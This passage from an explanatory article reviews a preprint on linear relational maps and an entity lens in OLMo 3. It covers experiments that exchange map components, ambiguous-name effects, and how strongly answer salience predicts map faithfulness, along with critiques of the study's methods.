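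At the other extreme, the map has to pick one name from hundreds, and Rohweder and colleagues suggest that this keeps faithfulness near zero whatever the subject's state contains. This fits Hernandez and colleagues' suggestion that some relations have too many possible objects. But a map can still work when each subject has a different object, as it does for capitals.

Chief executives have the lowest lens score of all 28 relations, so their poor map is less of an exception than it seems. The line still predicts a faithfulness of about 0.31 for them because currencies, universities and presidents' birth years have almost equally low lens scores but much better maps. The map for chief executives might have worked if the answers had been salient, but no relation in the dataset has hundreds of unique answers that are also salient, so the dataset can't separate the effects of a large range and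 low salience.

### Exchanging the parts of two maps

The entity lens resembles the subject term of a relational map. If the subject term mainly represents the subject, and the anchor mainly represents the relation, it should be possible to combine the anchor of one relation with the subject term of another:

$$\text{own: } \beta W_r s + b_r, \qquad \text{exchanged: } \beta W_{r'} s + b_r$$

Here the anchor is the whole added vector, $b_r$. The following invented scores for Australia show how the exchange could work. Both maps use the same subject term, which favours Australian cities:

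| Token | Subject term | Capital anchor | Total | Largest-city anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sydney | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Paris | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Each anchor alone gives Paris. With the subject term added, the capital anchor gives Canberra and the largest-city anchor gives Sydney, so the anchor determines which Australian city is the output.

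Rohweder and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3 with 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which the model names both correctly, so that an answer shows which relation prevailed. They also used 24 athletes for whom the data list both a sport and a playing position. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave:

| Relation of the anchor | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens | Anchor alone |
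|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the capital anchor with the subject term from the largest-city map still produces 12 correct capitals, including 11 of the 12 that the original map gets right. The anchor alone produces none, so the information that identifies the country must come from the subject term. Replacing the entity lens output with that of a different subject also produces no correct cities, so a vector of the right size is not enough.

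The exact tie depends on the reference subjects. When Rohweder and colleagues estimated the anchor from 500 random sets of other countries, the capital anchor produced an average of 10.7 capitals with its own subject term and 9.7 with the other. For largest cities, the averages were 11.3 and 9.3. The matrix therefore seems to contain a small part of the information about the relation.

This result refines Christ and colleagues' conclusion that the maps extract shared properties such as "country of X". A subject's country alone can't distinguish Canberra from Sydney. But a map whose matrix detects this shared property can still give the right capital if the matrix turns the country into a preference for words associated with it and the anchor adds a preference for capitals. The result also agrees with the swap in Claude, where one direction for France worked for several questions.

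The roles aren't completely separate, though. Rohweder and colleagues also took a subject term from a prompt about official currencies. With this substitute, the maps still named six of the 12 capitals and five of the 12 largest cities that the original maps name correctly. A matrix from another relation about cities is therefore a better substitute than one from a relation about money. The entity lens did about as badly for cities but almost matched the original maps for sports and positions, perhaps because athletes are known for their sport, while countries are known for many things besides their capital.

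Parents would be a stricter test, because 748 people in the data have both parents listed and both answers are people's names. But the maps for mothers and fathers almost never work, so there is nothing to preserve. The analysis also uses a scaling factor of 3, which Rohweder and colleagues chose after looking at an earlier version with the same athletes and some of the same countries. They call the analysis interventional, but it changes only the fitted map, so it doesn't show that OLMo 3 itself combines a country and a relation by adding two vectors.

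### Single facts and ambiguous names

Salience varies from fact to fact, since some musicians are much better known for their instrument than others. If salience determines whether a map works, then even within one relation the map should do better on subjects whose answer ranks higher in the lens. Rohweder and colleagues compared the two rankings subject by subject and found a median correlation across relations of only 0.24, with a range from −0.40 for universities to 0.66.

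They attribute part of this to names that the model resolves to a different person or thing, which they call reference competition. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in the lens is "whistlebl", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five include "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens shows "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computer numerical control. In each case the end of the name seems to affect the result more than the beginning, which helps explain why constellations are hard to read from a star's last token.

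Such mistakes can affect the lens and the map differently. The lens's prompt gives no hint of who is meant, whereas the map's prompt begins with eight examples of the relation. A list of actors could steer the model towards the right Sobel. The two readouts would then be about different people, and we could learn nothing about salience by comparing their ranks.

Answers like "University" add more noise, since the rank of that token has little to do with where someone studied. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers and checking which entity a model associates with each name. They haven't yet shown that the correlation for single facts rises once these problems are fixed.

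### How good is the case for salience?

The best support for salience comes from text that the model writes freely. Rohweder and colleagues had OLMo 3 write 90 tokens after each of two openings, "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First,", and counted how often the correct object appeared. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the object in its top five.

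They don't report how well it predicts the maps themselves, but the published numbers allow the comparison. Across the 14 relations, the rank correlation between the rate in free writing and the map's faithfulness is about 0.70:

| Relation | Object appears in free writing | Faithfulness of the map |
|---|---|---|
| City to country | 96% | 0.89 |
| Athlete to sport | 69% | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 29% | 0.88 |
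| Country to largest city | 21% | 0.92 |
| Country to currency | 20% | 0.40 |
| Person to father | 11% | 0.07 |

Free writing involves no Jacobians or hidden states, so this agreement can't be a side effect of using similar methods for the lens and the map. The estimate of the agreement is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.90. Largest cities come up about as rarely as currencies, but their map is far better. However, fewer than ten countries contribute to that map's score.

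Salience could also link the maps to training data, because text that often mentions a subject and object together would make the object more salient. But the evidence is correlational, as Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't show that the map uses the part of the hidden state that the lens reads. Some other difference between relations could make the answers both salient and easy to map. The names of countries and sports, for example, are common words with well-established meanings, while thousands of unrelated people share a father's first name. Comparisons within one relation, which produced the median of 0.24, would rule out this explanation.

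The choice of settings may also inflate the main correlation. Rohweder and colleagues picked each map's layer and scaling factor using the same subjects they then scored. They fixed the lens at layer 17 for all relations, the layer that also worked best for 15 of the 28 maps, and did not test the correlation at other layers. The preprint is from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it, although the published code reruns all seven models in about 35 hours on one graphics processor.
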